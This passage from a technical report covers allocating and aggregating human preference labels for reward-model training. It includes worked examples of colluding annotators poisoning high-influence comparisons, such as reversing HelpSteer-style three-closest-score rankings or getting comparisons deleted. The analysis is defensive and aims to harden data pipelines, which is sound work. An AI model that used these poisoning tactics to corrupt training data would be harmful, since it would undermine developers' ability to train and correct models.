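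Suppose, as an invented example, that all the weights are 1, P is 0.8, and the classifier gives one class a 90% chance.

| Labels so far | Score |
|---|---|
| One label, against the classifier | 0.53 |
| Two labels, one each way | 0.60 |
| No labels | 0.70 |
| One label, matching the classifier | 0.73 |

ActiveLab ranks an item whose only label the classifier contradicts ahead of one on which two annotators disagree. This is an advantage over entropy, which would never return to an item with a single label. Predictions from models that haven't seen the item did poorly in Ipeirotis and colleagues' test, but they work here because ActiveLab compares them directly with the item's label. Model uncertainty ignores that label, so it can reveal a bad one only if training on it disturbs the models.

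Goh and Mueller tested the method on sensor data from a robot, with simulated annotators who made mistakes 15% of the time, and on photographs with real human labels. Averaged over five runs, the method trained more accurate classifiers than the others they compared. They left out impact sampling because running it on the photographs would have taken too much computation.

ActiveLab measures doubt too. Two comparisons with identical votes and predictions get the same score even if one has ten times the influence.

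| Strategy | What gives an item priority | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Few labels | Neither |
| Label uncertainty | Few labels or a close split | Doubt |
| Model uncertainty | Models' average prediction near one half | Doubt |
| Impact sampling | Large change in predictions from a new label | Influence |
| ActiveLab | Weak support for the consensus label | Doubt |

### How much can adaptivity save?

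In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) studied workers of varying reliability who answer one batch of questions and never return. They proved that in this setting even the best adaptive scheme can reduce the number of labels needed by no more than a constant factor. They attributed this limit to the workers not returning, and expected adaptivity to help more on platforms that can recognise good workers and use them again.

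Their model also made every item equally hard, so no item needed more labels than another. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, let difficulty vary and got a different answer. Their result uses these symbols (σ² here has nothing to do with the logistic function σ):

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Number of items |
| Γ | Total number of labels bought |
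| ε | Target for the average probability that an item's final label is wrong |
| p_j | Probability that worker j reports the answer as he or she perceives it |
| σ² | Average of (2p_j − 1)² over workers: 1 if all are perfectly reliable, 0 if all guess |
| q_i | Probability that a worker perceives item i as positive |
| λ_i | (2q_i − 1)²: 1 for an unambiguous item, 0 for a toss-up |
| λ | Harmonic mean of the λ_i, which is one divided by the average of 1/λ_i |
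| λ_min | The smallest λ_i, belonging to the hardest item |

A worker's label can be wrong because the item is ambiguous or because the worker is unreliable. The two effects multiply. If A is worker j's accuracy on item i (taking the correct answer as positive), then

$$2A - 1 = (2q_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

With q_i = 0.75 and p_j = 0.9, for example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the worker is right 70% of the time. Telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one takes a number of tosses proportional to one over the square of the bias. The number of labels an item needs is therefore proportional to 1/(λ_iσ²), and squares appear throughout the theory for this reason. Up to constant factors, the total budgets needed to reach the error target are

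$$\Gamma_{\text{adaptive}} \sim \frac{m}{\lambda\sigma^2}\log\frac1\varepsilon, \qquad \Gamma_{\text{non-adaptive}} \sim \frac{m}{\lambda_{\min}\sigma^2}\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

A non-adaptive scheme can't tell in advance which items are hardest, so it has to budget as many labels for every item as the hardest ones need.

Suppose half the items are unambiguous, with λ_i = 1, and on the other half a perfectly reliable worker would be right three times in four, so λ_i = 0.25. The average of 1/λ_i is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so λ = 0.4. An adaptive scheme then needs 2.5 times as many labels as it would if every item were unambiguous, while a non-adaptive scheme needs 4 times as many, so the adaptive scheme uses 37.5% fewer labels. With an average of ten labels per item, the ideal split is about four for each unambiguous item and sixteen for each ambiguous one.

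Khetan and Oh's scheme starts without information about which items are hard. It collects a moderate number of labels for every item and computes a confidence score for each item. It then permanently settles the items whose scores pass a threshold. The rest go on to later rounds, which collect more labels per item. In a simulation with 1,800 items and three levels of difficulty, the scheme reached an error rate of 0.2% with 180 labels per item, compared with 360 for the non-adaptive version. Both label counts are high because 70% of the simulated workers answered at random. The scheme also requires the mix of difficulties and the overall quality of the workers as inputs, and the proof assumes that an oracle supplies the average difficulty of the unsettled items.

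In their closest test to preference labeling, 28 workers judged which of two colors was more similar to a third, across 50 questions. However, this tested methods of combining answers, not the adaptive scheme.

The theory fits dishonest workers badly. An honest worker with p_j = 0.9 contributes 0.64 to the average that defines σ², while a perfect liar, who always gives the wrong answer, has p_j = 0 and contributes 1. If 10% of an honest workforce became perfect liars, σ² would rise from 0.64 to 0.676 and the number of labels given by the formula would fall. This makes sense mathematically, because an algorithm that has identified a perfect liar can reverse the answers. But the colluders in the running example lie about 5,000 comparisons and may answer the rest honestly, so no single p_j describes them.

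The other problem is that the target, ε, is an average over items, so a wrong label on a comparison that barely affects the model counts as much as one on a comparison that changes it a lot. A developer defending against false labels should want a low influence-weighted error, which is the sum of each comparison's probability of error times its influence.

### Weighing influence against doubt

A simple rule for meeting that target is to give the next two labels to the comparison with the largest product of influence and expected fall in majority-vote error. This rule does not come from any of the papers above, and the figures below are calculated, not experimental. The rule adds labels in pairs because a second label alone can only confirm the first or create a tie. If ties are broken by a coin toss, two labels are exactly as accurate as one.

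When annotators err independently and each is right with probability p, going from 2k−1 labels to 2k+1 reduces the error of a majority vote by

$$\binom{2k-1}{k}\,[p(1-p)]^k\,(2p-1)$$

For the first repeat, k = 1 and this is p(1−p)(2p−1). It is zero when p is 1, because there is nothing to correct, and when p is one half, because more guesses don't help. It is largest when p is about 0.79.

| | Error with 1 label | With 3 | With 5 | Fall from 1 to 3 | Fall from 3 to 5 |
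|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear comparison, p = 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.072 | 0.019 |
| Near-tie, p = 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.048 | 0.035 |

If the two comparisons have equal influence, the clear one gets the first repeat because its score is 0.072 and the near-tie's is 0.048, even though the near-tie's label is four times as likely to be wrong. The near-tie goes first only if it has more than 1.5 times the influence of the clear comparison. With twice the influence, for example, its score is 0.096.

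If the two comparisons have equal influence, the next five pairs of labels go to the near-tie. The near-tie reaches 11 labels before the clear comparison gets a fourth, and its majority vote is still wrong about a quarter of the time. It would need close to 90 labels to match the 2.8% error that the clear comparison reaches with three. A developer should probably cap the number of labels on any one comparison.

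Adapting to difficulty alone gains very little on a budget like the running example's. Suppose that half of the 5,000 high-influence comparisons are clear, half are near-ties, and all have equal influence. Five labels each would leave about 815 wrong majority votes if every annotator were honest. With the same 20,000 extra labels, the rule gives three labels to each clear comparison and seven to each near-tie, which leaves about 795. The savings in Khetan and Oh's simulation came from pushing errors close to zero with well over a hundred labels per item. The rule's allocation is also worse against collusion, because two colluders can outvote the third annotator on a clear comparison, whereas it would take three if the comparison had five labels.

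Influence matters more. Suppose every comparison has p = 0.9 and the 5,000 high-influence ones have three times the influence of the rest. If everyone is honest, the first pair of extra labels on a high-influence comparison scores 3 × 0.072 = 0.216, so all 5,000 get a second and third label. Another pair would score only 0.058, less than the 0.072 for the first pair on an ordinary comparison, so five labels are too many if the only aim is to guard against honest mistakes. The other half of the extra labels would go to ordinary comparisons instead.

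This changes if colluders lie whenever they receive a high-influence comparison, because a randomly chosen annotator then labels it correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A fourth and fifth label now score 0.132, well above 0.072, and a sixth and seventh score 0.068, just below it. So the rule gives each high-influence comparison five labels, which uses exactly the 20,000 extra labels of the running example. With these values of p and α, five labels remain the best choice as long as the high-influence comparisons have about 1.6 to 3.2 times the influence of the rest.

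The calculation needs p for each comparison, which a developer doesn't know in advance. A developer can roughly estimate p from a preliminary reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula. But if colluders have corrupted that model's training data, the estimates could send the extra labels to the wrong comparisons.

### When to stop, and how many labels to require first

The simplest rule is to stop when the money runs out. For a single comparison, a better rule is to stop when further labels can't change the majority. Lin and colleagues call this j/k-relabeling. The developer requests up to k labels but stops as soon as j of them agree, where j is the smallest majority of k. With k = 5, the developer stops at three matching labels. The verdict is always the same as if all five annotators had answered, so stopping early gives colluders no extra opportunity.

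In the running example with p = 0.9 and the colluders attacking, settling a high-influence comparison would take 3.6 labels on average, for a total of about 18,000 labels instead of 25,000. The developer has to wait for answers before requesting more, and has fewer shared comparisons for judging each annotator's reliability. The best k is hard to predict. In Lin and colleagues' simulations with 90 features, accuracy improved as k rose from 1 to 5 and then declined, because the repeats used up labels that could have gone to new items.

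Other rules, such as Khetan and Oh's, stop collecting labels when a confidence score passes a threshold. A rule could also stop when label uncertainty falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, three matching labels would not be enough, because the uncertainty would still be 0.0625, but a fourth would lower it to 0.031. These thresholds depend on the assumption that annotators make independent mistakes. If four colluders happened to answer first, the scheme would stop collecting labels for that comparison and record high confidence in the false label.

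Karger and colleagues describe a stopping rule for a whole dataset. The developer guesses the quality of the workforce, labels everything in two separate runs, and compares the results. If the runs agree on at least a fraction 1−2ε of the items, the developer stops. Otherwise, the developer assumes the workforce is worse than first guessed and buys more labels. This rule could easily miss an attack on a few important comparisons. The two runs could disagree on all 5,000 high-influence comparisons and still agree on 95% of the dataset, which meets the threshold when ε = 0.025.

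The most dangerous choice is to begin with one label per comparison and buy more only after a disagreement, because a disagreement requires at least two labels and the scheme would never buy the second. In the running example, colluders would supply the first label on about 500 of the high-influence comparisons, and all of those false labels would stand. The rule would be a mistake even with honest annotators. If they all have the same accuracy, the chance that the leading answer is wrong depends only on the size of its lead, so at p = 0.9 a lone label and a 2–1 split are both wrong 10% of the time.

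When a comparison's only label is false, ActiveLab would sometimes catch it because the classifier contradicts it, but probably not where similar comparisons are scarce. A developer therefore needs to set a minimum number of labels for each high-influence comparison before collecting any, and the minimum has to be high enough that a few colluders can't meet it by themselves. Two colluders can settle a comparison if the developer starts with two labels and buys a third only when they differ. Requiring three matching labels raises the number of colluders needed to three. The flip-impact score suits setting these minimums because it doesn't depend on the labels, so colluders can't lower a comparison's minimum through their answers.

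## How are conflicting labels combined into one?

If every high-influence comparison gets five labels, the labels will disagree on many of them. Even five honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time are unanimous on only about a third of comparisons. Training requires one winner per comparison, or at least a probability that one response is better, so the developer needs a rule for combining the five labels into one.

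### Majority and weighted majority

Under a majority vote, the response with more labels wins. The rule has nothing to tune and needs no information about the annotators. It implicitly treats them as equally reliable and independent of one another, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey of aggregation methods. If one annotator is much more accurate than the rest, a simple count loses some of the information in that person's labels.

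A developer who knows each annotator's accuracy can do better with Bayes' rule. Suppose annotator j is right with probability p_j whichever response is better, the annotators err independently, and each response is equally likely to be better before any labels arrive. Let F be the annotators who chose the first response and S those who chose the second. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{first is better}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{second is better}\mid\text{labels})} = \prod_{j\in F}\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\;\prod_{j\in S}\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

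Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each label for the first response adds

$$w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

and each label for the second subtracts it. If the total is positive, the first response is more likely to be the better one. So the best rule under these assumptions is a vote in which annotator j has weight w_j. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) traces this kind of optimal rule to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982.

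An annotator with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with accuracy 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. Four of the weaker annotators have a combined weight of 1.62, so the accurate annotator outvotes them, but six would outvote the accurate annotator. With four against one, the odds are 9 to 5.06 in favor of the accurate annotator's answer, which gives it a 64% chance of being correct. An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their label counts as evidence for the other response.

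If all annotators are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule is a majority vote. The honest annotators in the running example are equally accurate, so weighting could help there only by reducing the colluders' weight.

The developer can estimate each annotator's accuracy from gold comparisons, but estimates from small samples can be too extreme. An annotator who gets all 20 gold comparisons right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, which would overrule any number of other annotators. The usual fix is add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the annotator's record. The estimated accuracy then becomes 21/22, or about 0.955, and the weight becomes 3.04.

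"Weighted majority" is also the name of an online algorithm by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth that solves a different problem, predicting a sequence of outcomes from the advice of several experts. All experts start with the same weight, and the algorithm predicts the outcome with the most weight behind it. After each outcome, it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by a fixed factor, such as one half. With a factor of one half, it makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the best expert, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. This guarantee would be very attractive here because it holds even if the experts coordinate their errors. But the algorithm needs the correct answer after every prediction, and for most comparisons the correct label is never revealed.

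Annotators' weights can also be updated using the consensus instead of the true labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested a rule of this kind that a company had used in production. Each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted vote, falls by 0.1 when they disagree, and stays between 0 and 2. The test used 12 simulated annotators: five with accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five between 0.58 and 0.72, and two between 0.35 and 0.50.

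The rule was exactly as accurate as a plain majority vote with three labels per item, and about two percentage points more accurate with seven. An annotator's weight eventually rises to the cap if they agree with the consensus more than half the time, so the accurate and the mediocre annotators both finished with a median weight of 2.0. The log-odds formula would have given typical accurate and mediocre annotators weights of about 2.3 and 0.6, respectively.

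### Dawid–Skene

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate annotators' accuracies from the labels alone, without gold comparisons. They developed it to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. The same model works for preference comparisons if the two classes are "first response better" and "second response better".

The correct label of each comparison is a hidden variable, and a fraction d_k of comparisons have correct label k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, whose entry π^(j)_kl is the probability that the annotator answers l when the correct answer is k. The matrix can describe habits that a single accuracy figure can't, such as leaning towards whichever response appears second. An annotator with that habit might be right 95% of the time when the second response is better and only 80% when the first is. The model's main assumption is that annotators'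 answers are conditionally independent, meaning that once the correct label is fixed, one annotator's answer carries no further information about another's.

If the developer knew the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the correct labels. If the developer knew the correct labels, counting would give the matrices. Dawid and Skene started with neither and alternated between the two calculations, a procedure called expectation–maximization (EM). The E step computes q_ik, the probability that k is the correct label for comparison i, using the current matrices:

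$$q_{ik} = \frac{d_k\prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,l_{ij}}}{\sum_{k'} d_{k'}\prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k',\,l_{ij}}}$$

Here l_ij is the label that annotator j gave, and the products cover everyone who labeled comparison i. The M step then re-estimates the matrices and the class frequencies from those probabilities:

$$\pi^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_i q_{ik}\,\mathbf{1}[l_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i q_{ik}}, \qquad d_k = \frac1N\sum_i q_{ik}$$

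The sums in the formula for π cover the comparisons that annotator j labeled. Each comparison counts toward a class according to its probability of belonging to that class, so a comparison with a 97% chance counts as 0.97. The two steps repeat until the estimates almost stop changing. The result may be only locally best and can depend on the starting point, for which majority vote is a common choice.

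The one-coin model is a simpler version that gives each annotator a single accuracy p_j. If the classes are equally common, its E step is the weighted majority vote with log-odds weights, so the method amounts to a weighted vote that also estimates the weights.

### Working through one round

Suppose three annotators label the same six comparisons. A and B always agree, and C differs from them on two. The one-coin version starts by treating the majority vote as correct, so A and B are right on all six and C is right on four. With add-one smoothing, the first accuracy estimates are 7/8 for A and B and 5/8 for C.

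On a disputed comparison, A's and B's labels each multiply the odds of their shared answer by 7, and C's label divides them by 5/3. The odds are 7 × 7 × 3/5 = 29.4, so the probability that A and B are right is 29.4/30.4, or 0.967. On an undisputed comparison, C's label multiplies the odds by 5/3, and the probability is 0.988. The next M step uses these probabilities in place of the original votes.

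| | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C | P(A and B right), disputed | P(all right), undisputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Round 2 | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.958 | 0.985 |
| Final | 0.855 | 0.628 | 0.954 | 0.983 |

The verdicts are the same as a majority vote would give, but each now has a probability. That probability is reliable only if the annotators make their errors independently. If A and B were colluding and C were honest, these six comparisons could produce the same labels, and the model would still give the false answer a probability of 0.967 in the first round.

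A developer can train on the probability directly, by weighting the loss for each possible winner by its chance of being correct:

$$-q\log\sigma(z) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-z)$$

A full label flip shifts a log-linear policy's gradient by β times the feature difference v, so training with probability q on the correct label shifts it by (1−q)βv. At q = 0.967, the shift is 3.3% of that from a full flip. At q = 0.64, the figure for the accurate annotator who outvoted four others, it is 36%. A hard vote would record both answers as certain. Training on probabilities helps when the labels are uncertain, but it gives little protection when several colluders agree, because the model that combines the labels then assigns a high probability to the false one.

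### The label swap and the need for overlap

Reversing every inferred correct label in any Dawid–Skene solution, and replacing each annotator's accuracy p with 1−p, gives a second solution under which the observed labels are exactly as probable. In the six-comparison example, the second solution gives A and B accuracies of 1/8 and C an accuracy of 3/8. Distinguishing an accurate workforce from a consistently wrong one therefore requires an assumption from outside the labels.

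In practice, people assume that most labels are right. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) handles the same ambiguity in related models by starting the algorithm from the majority vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) runs Dawid–Skene on the verdicts of language-model judges and picks whichever orientation agrees better with majority votes. A few gold comparisons would also resolve the ambiguity, as would one annotator whom the developer knows to be right more often than not.

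The model learns about accuracy only from agreement, so annotators have to label some of the same comparisons. In the one-coin version, if annotators j and k agree on a fraction a_jk of the comparisons they share, then on average

$$2a_{jk} - 1 = (2p_j-1)(2p_k-1)$$

Two annotators alone are not enough. An agreement rate of 82% could mean that both are 90% accurate, or that one is perfect and the other is right 82% of the time. A third annotator provides three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies, and the equations can be solved:

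$$(2p_A-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{AC}-1)}{2a_{BC}-1}$$

Suppose A and B agree 82% of the time and each agrees with C 74% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64, so 2p_A − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8. A's accuracy is therefore 0.9, or 0.1 in the mirror-image solution.

The survey reports a similar result for the full model with confusion matrices, which can be identified under mild conditions from the labels of three annotators who share enough items. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) proved in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that overlaps between pairs of annotators are enough if the pool contains reliable annotators for each class. Since nobody knows in advance who the reliable annotators are, the paper suggests assigning work so that every pair shares some items.

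In the running example, random assignment gives each pair of annotators only about 2.5 high-influence comparisons in common, far too few to measure how often two people agree. Dawid–Skene is less limited by this because it pools the evidence across annotators. Each annotator labels about 125 of the high-influence comparisons, and other people supply about 500 labels on those same comparisons. The annotator's remaining 475 labels are on comparisons that nobody else labeled, and in the one-coin model with equally common classes they provide no information about the annotator's accuracy. The developer can still use the annotator's estimated accuracy on the shared comparisons as the probability that each of those labels is correct.

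Splitting the annotators into 20 fixed teams of ten would increase the overlap to about 56 shared comparisons per pair. But this would give colluders on the same team the repeated shared comparisons they need.

### Is it better than voting?

Dawid–Skene has performed fairly well on real human labels. The survey reports error rates on three datasets labeled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site.

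| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Majority vote error | Dawid–Skene error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

The most striking improvement, on Bluebird, is a difference of ten items, so the other two rows deserve more weight. A more elaborate method is not always better than a vote. For example, Karger and colleagues' message-passing algorithm had an error rate of 52% on TREC and 40% on RTE.

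The largest gains claimed for Dawid–Skene come from simulations. In Beskorovainyi's test, its accuracy in recovering labels was six to seven percentage points higher than majority vote's, and 3.0 to 3.5 points higher when the pool contained no adversarial annotators. Some of this gain carried over to a text classifier trained on the combined labels. With five labels per item, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.988 with Dawid–Skene and 0.970 with majority vote, compared with 0.997 when trained on correct labels. *STABLEVAL* (2026) also used artificially generated labels, with up to 40% adversarial annotators. Dawid–Skene kept the lowest error, while majority vote degraded sharply.

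Each of Beskorovainyi's adversaries, however, was equally inaccurate on every item and made errors independently of the others. The colluders in the running example lie only on selected items and tell the same lie, so these results probably overstate how much the method would help against them.

Dawid–Skene helps much less when annotators share their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The most common answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had kept the same individual accuracies but erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were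 independent.

A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the votes are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and the ideal of independent votes, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem in ten language-model judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate models in that study had more strongly correlated errors, at 0.56.

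Human annotators probably don't share errors to this extent, but colluders share them deliberately, and a rule that assumes independence will treat each colluder's answer as independent evidence. An extension of Dawid–Skene is meant to fix this by clustering annotators whose answers are correlated, working out a single answer for each cluster, and then combining the clusters. In principle, 20 colluders would count as one vote. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, reported in the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, the extension was more accurate than ordinary Dawid–Skene. But 2.5 shared comparisons per pair of annotators are too few to estimate the correlations that the clustering needs.

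Dawid–Skene also ignores differences in difficulty, which would be a weakness even if every annotator were honest. It gives an annotator the same accuracy on every comparison. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on clear comparisons and 55% of the time on near-ties, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 75%, so the model gives three matching labels a 96% chance of being right. On a near-tie the real chance is 65%, so the model would be most overconfident on near-ties, where extra labels are least informative.

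Item response theory, developed by psychologists to analyse tests, estimates a difficulty for each item and an ability for each person. Wullschleger and colleagues applied it to six datasets of real crowdsourced labels without giving it the correct answers. It was more consistent across datasets than most of the alternatives, but it wasn't always the most accurate. Its simplest form also fits near-ties badly, because its predicted accuracy falls towards zero as difficulty rises. An older model called GLAD multiplies ability by a factor that shrinks with difficulty, so its predicted accuracy falls towards one half, which matches how honest annotators perform on near-ties. Other reliability models are based on the Bradley–Terry formula and have the same property.

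Majority vote still makes sense for a small pool of good annotators. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses it to combine the answers of eleven language models, citing earlier studies in which it beat Dawid–Skene with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. When annotators are about equally good, weighting their votes helps little, and estimating the weights adds noise. A developer who is unsure can score both methods on gold comparisons that each have several labels, much as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a small trusted set to choose between voting rules. This shows which method handles ordinary mistakes better, but it can miss collusion if colluders answer the gold comparisons honestly.

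### Keeping the three labels that agree most

NVIDIA used a different rule for its HelpSteer datasets, which it released for training reward models. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Three people rated each response at first, and if their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, so roughly a fifth of the responses went to five. The dataset therefore used adaptive redundancy, but based on disagreement instead of influence.

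The NVIDIA team collected up to five ratings and kept the three that agreed most. They then discarded a prompt if the remaining ratings for either response differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. All stages of filtering and review together excluded about half of the annotations they had collected.

Two later datasets apply a similar rule to direct comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators score each pair of responses −3, −2 or −1 if the first is better, and 1, 2 or 3 if the second is. The scale omits zero to force a choice. The developers average the three closest scores and round to the nearest whole number. They drop the comparison if the three scores span more than 2 points or the rounded average is zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale and also keeps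 the three closest scores, for more than 40,000 comparisons with over 6,400 annotators.

All three papers report high agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ. This metric compares the average squared difference between two annotators' scores with the average expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the differences are squared, a 4-point gap counts 16 times as much as a 1-point gap.

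| Data | Before filtering or improvements | After the first changes | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, comparisons | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |

In HelpSteer2, the figure rose from 0.465 to 0.706 because the team clarified the guidelines, its vendor reviewed annotations and removed people who often disagreed with others, and the team kept only the three closest ratings. Discarding the samples with wide disagreement then raised the figure to 0.791. In HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering alone produced the increase from 0.489 to 0.878.

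Discarding outliers automatically raises agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are right. If five people labeled every comparison by tossing a coin, at least three labels would always match, so keeping the three that agree most would leave three identical labels on every comparison. Agreement would rise from chance level to perfect, but the labels would still contain no information.

The reward models' scores are better evidence that the HelpSteer2 data are good. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, 79.1% on Open Assistant, a volunteer-made dataset, and 73.9% on Anthropic's dataset. But the datasets also had different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filtering rule. It also didn't involve dishonest annotators.

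### How two colluders in five can win

The rule favors scores that are close together, so colluders can exploit it by submitting identical scores. The calculations that follow apply the published rules to invented scores. Suppose three honest annotators rate a response 2, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and two colluders both rate it 1. The honest ratings span 2 points, while 1, 1 and 2 span only 1 point, so the rule keeps 1, 1 and 2 and discards the 3 and the 4. The average is then 1.33, compared with 3 from the honest annotators alone. If everyone rates the other response 2, the two colluders have reversed the ranking despite being outnumbered.

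In HelpSteer2 the outcome would also depend on who answered first, because a fourth and fifth person rate a response only if the first three disagree by more than 2 points. Of the ten possible sets of first three annotators, seven reverse the ranking, two produce a tie and one preserves the honest result. That one is the set of three honest annotators, whose ratings of 2, 3 and 4 are close enough for the process to stop before either colluder takes part.

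Taking the median of all five ratings would be safer. When three of the five annotators are honest, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest ratings. Here the median would be 2, so the response would tie with the other one instead of losing to it.

Labels in the comparison datasets are harder to reverse because the scale has no zero. If the three honest annotators all choose the correct side, any three scores that include both signs and span no more than 2 points must consist of 1s and −1s. Their average rounds to zero, so the developer drops the comparison. The two colluders can therefore sometimes get a comparison dropped, but they can't reverse it. A scale with a tie option would lose this protection. With honest scores of 0, 1 and 2 and two colluding scores of −1, the three closest scores are −1, −1 and 0. Their average of −0.67 rounds to −1, so the wrong response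 wins even though just as many annotators preferred the correct one.

An attacker may only need to get comparisons dropped, since losing high-influence comparisons is especially harmful. When only three people label a comparison, one dissenter is enough to get it dropped, because either the scores span more than 2 points or their average rounds to zero. HelpSteer3-Preference makes this even easier, because annotators can mark that neither response is valid, and the team removes any comparison with even one such mark. In the running example, at least one colluder would be among the five annotators on about 41% of the high-influence comparisons, so under that rule the colluders could delete roughly 2,060 of the 5,000. Sending a comparison with one such mark to another annotator would cost a little more, but a single colluder could no longer delete it alone.

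## How is annotator reliability estimated when the labels are preferences?

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator's accuracy depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. The same annotator is right 60% of the time when the gap is 0.41 and 90% of the time when it is 2.20. The one-coin and Dawid–Skene models don't account for this, so their reliability estimates depend on which comparisons each annotator received. Suppose annotators A and B are equally careful, but 80% of A's comparisons have the larger gap and the rest have the smaller one, while B's proportions are reversed. A will be right 84% of the time and B 66%. The log-odds formula then gives A's vote two and a half times the weight of B's, even though they would be equally accurate on any given comparison.

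Random assignment gives annotators a similar mix of near-ties and clear comparisons over several hundred labels, but each label still gets the wrong weight. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that a label is correct equal the score gap, so a label should add 0.41 to the log-odds on the near-tie and 2.20 on the clear comparison. Dawid–Skene uses the average accuracy of 75%, which adds 1.10 on both, so it is overconfident on near-ties.

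### Putting reliability inside Bradley–Terry

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, estimates the quality of the items and the reliability of the annotators together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe it as a mixture of two rankings, the true one and its reverse. Annotator s answers from the true ranking with probability η_s and from the reversed one otherwise:

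$$P_s(w \text{ beats } l) = \eta_s\,\sigma(r_w - r_l) + (1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(r_l - r_w)$$

A good annotator has η_s near 1, a random one has ½, and one who reverses every answer has 0. Shejole and colleagues use a different formula, the Boltzmann-rational model, in which reliability multiplies the score gap:

$$P_s(w \text{ beats } l) = \sigma\big(\beta_s(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

Here β_s (unrelated to the β in DPO) is 1 for a good annotator, 0 for a random one and −1 for an adversary. The two models' predictions differ most for obvious comparisons. The table uses values of η_s and β_s that make both unreliable annotators right 75% of the time at a gap of 2.20.

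| Score gap | Good annotator | Crowd-BT, η = 0.81 | Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 56% | 55% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 5.00 | 99% | 81% | 92% |

Crowd-BT fits an annotator who sometimes hits the wrong button, as often on easy comparisons as on hard ones. The Boltzmann-rational model fits an annotator who reads too quickly and misses small differences but notices large ones. Neither model fits a colluder who lies about selected comparisons and answers the rest carefully.

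### BoRaEM

Shejole and colleagues fit the Boltzmann-rational model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. The scores and the reliabilities appear only as a product inside σ, which makes them hard to estimate together. BoRaEM handles this with Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which adds a hidden variable for each label. Given the hidden variables, the log-likelihood is quadratic in the scores and in the reliabilities, so each has an exact update when the other is held fixed.

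1. Start every annotator at β_s = 0.8.
2. For each label i, take the current gap d_i between the recorded winner and loser. It is negative if the label contradicts the current scores. Compute u_i = β_s d_i and the expected value of the hidden variable, κ_i = tanh(u_i/2)/(2u_i), which is ¼ at u_i = 0 and falls as u_i moves away from zero.
3. With the κ_i fixed, alternate between solving a set of linear equations for the scores and updating each annotator's reliability:

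$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

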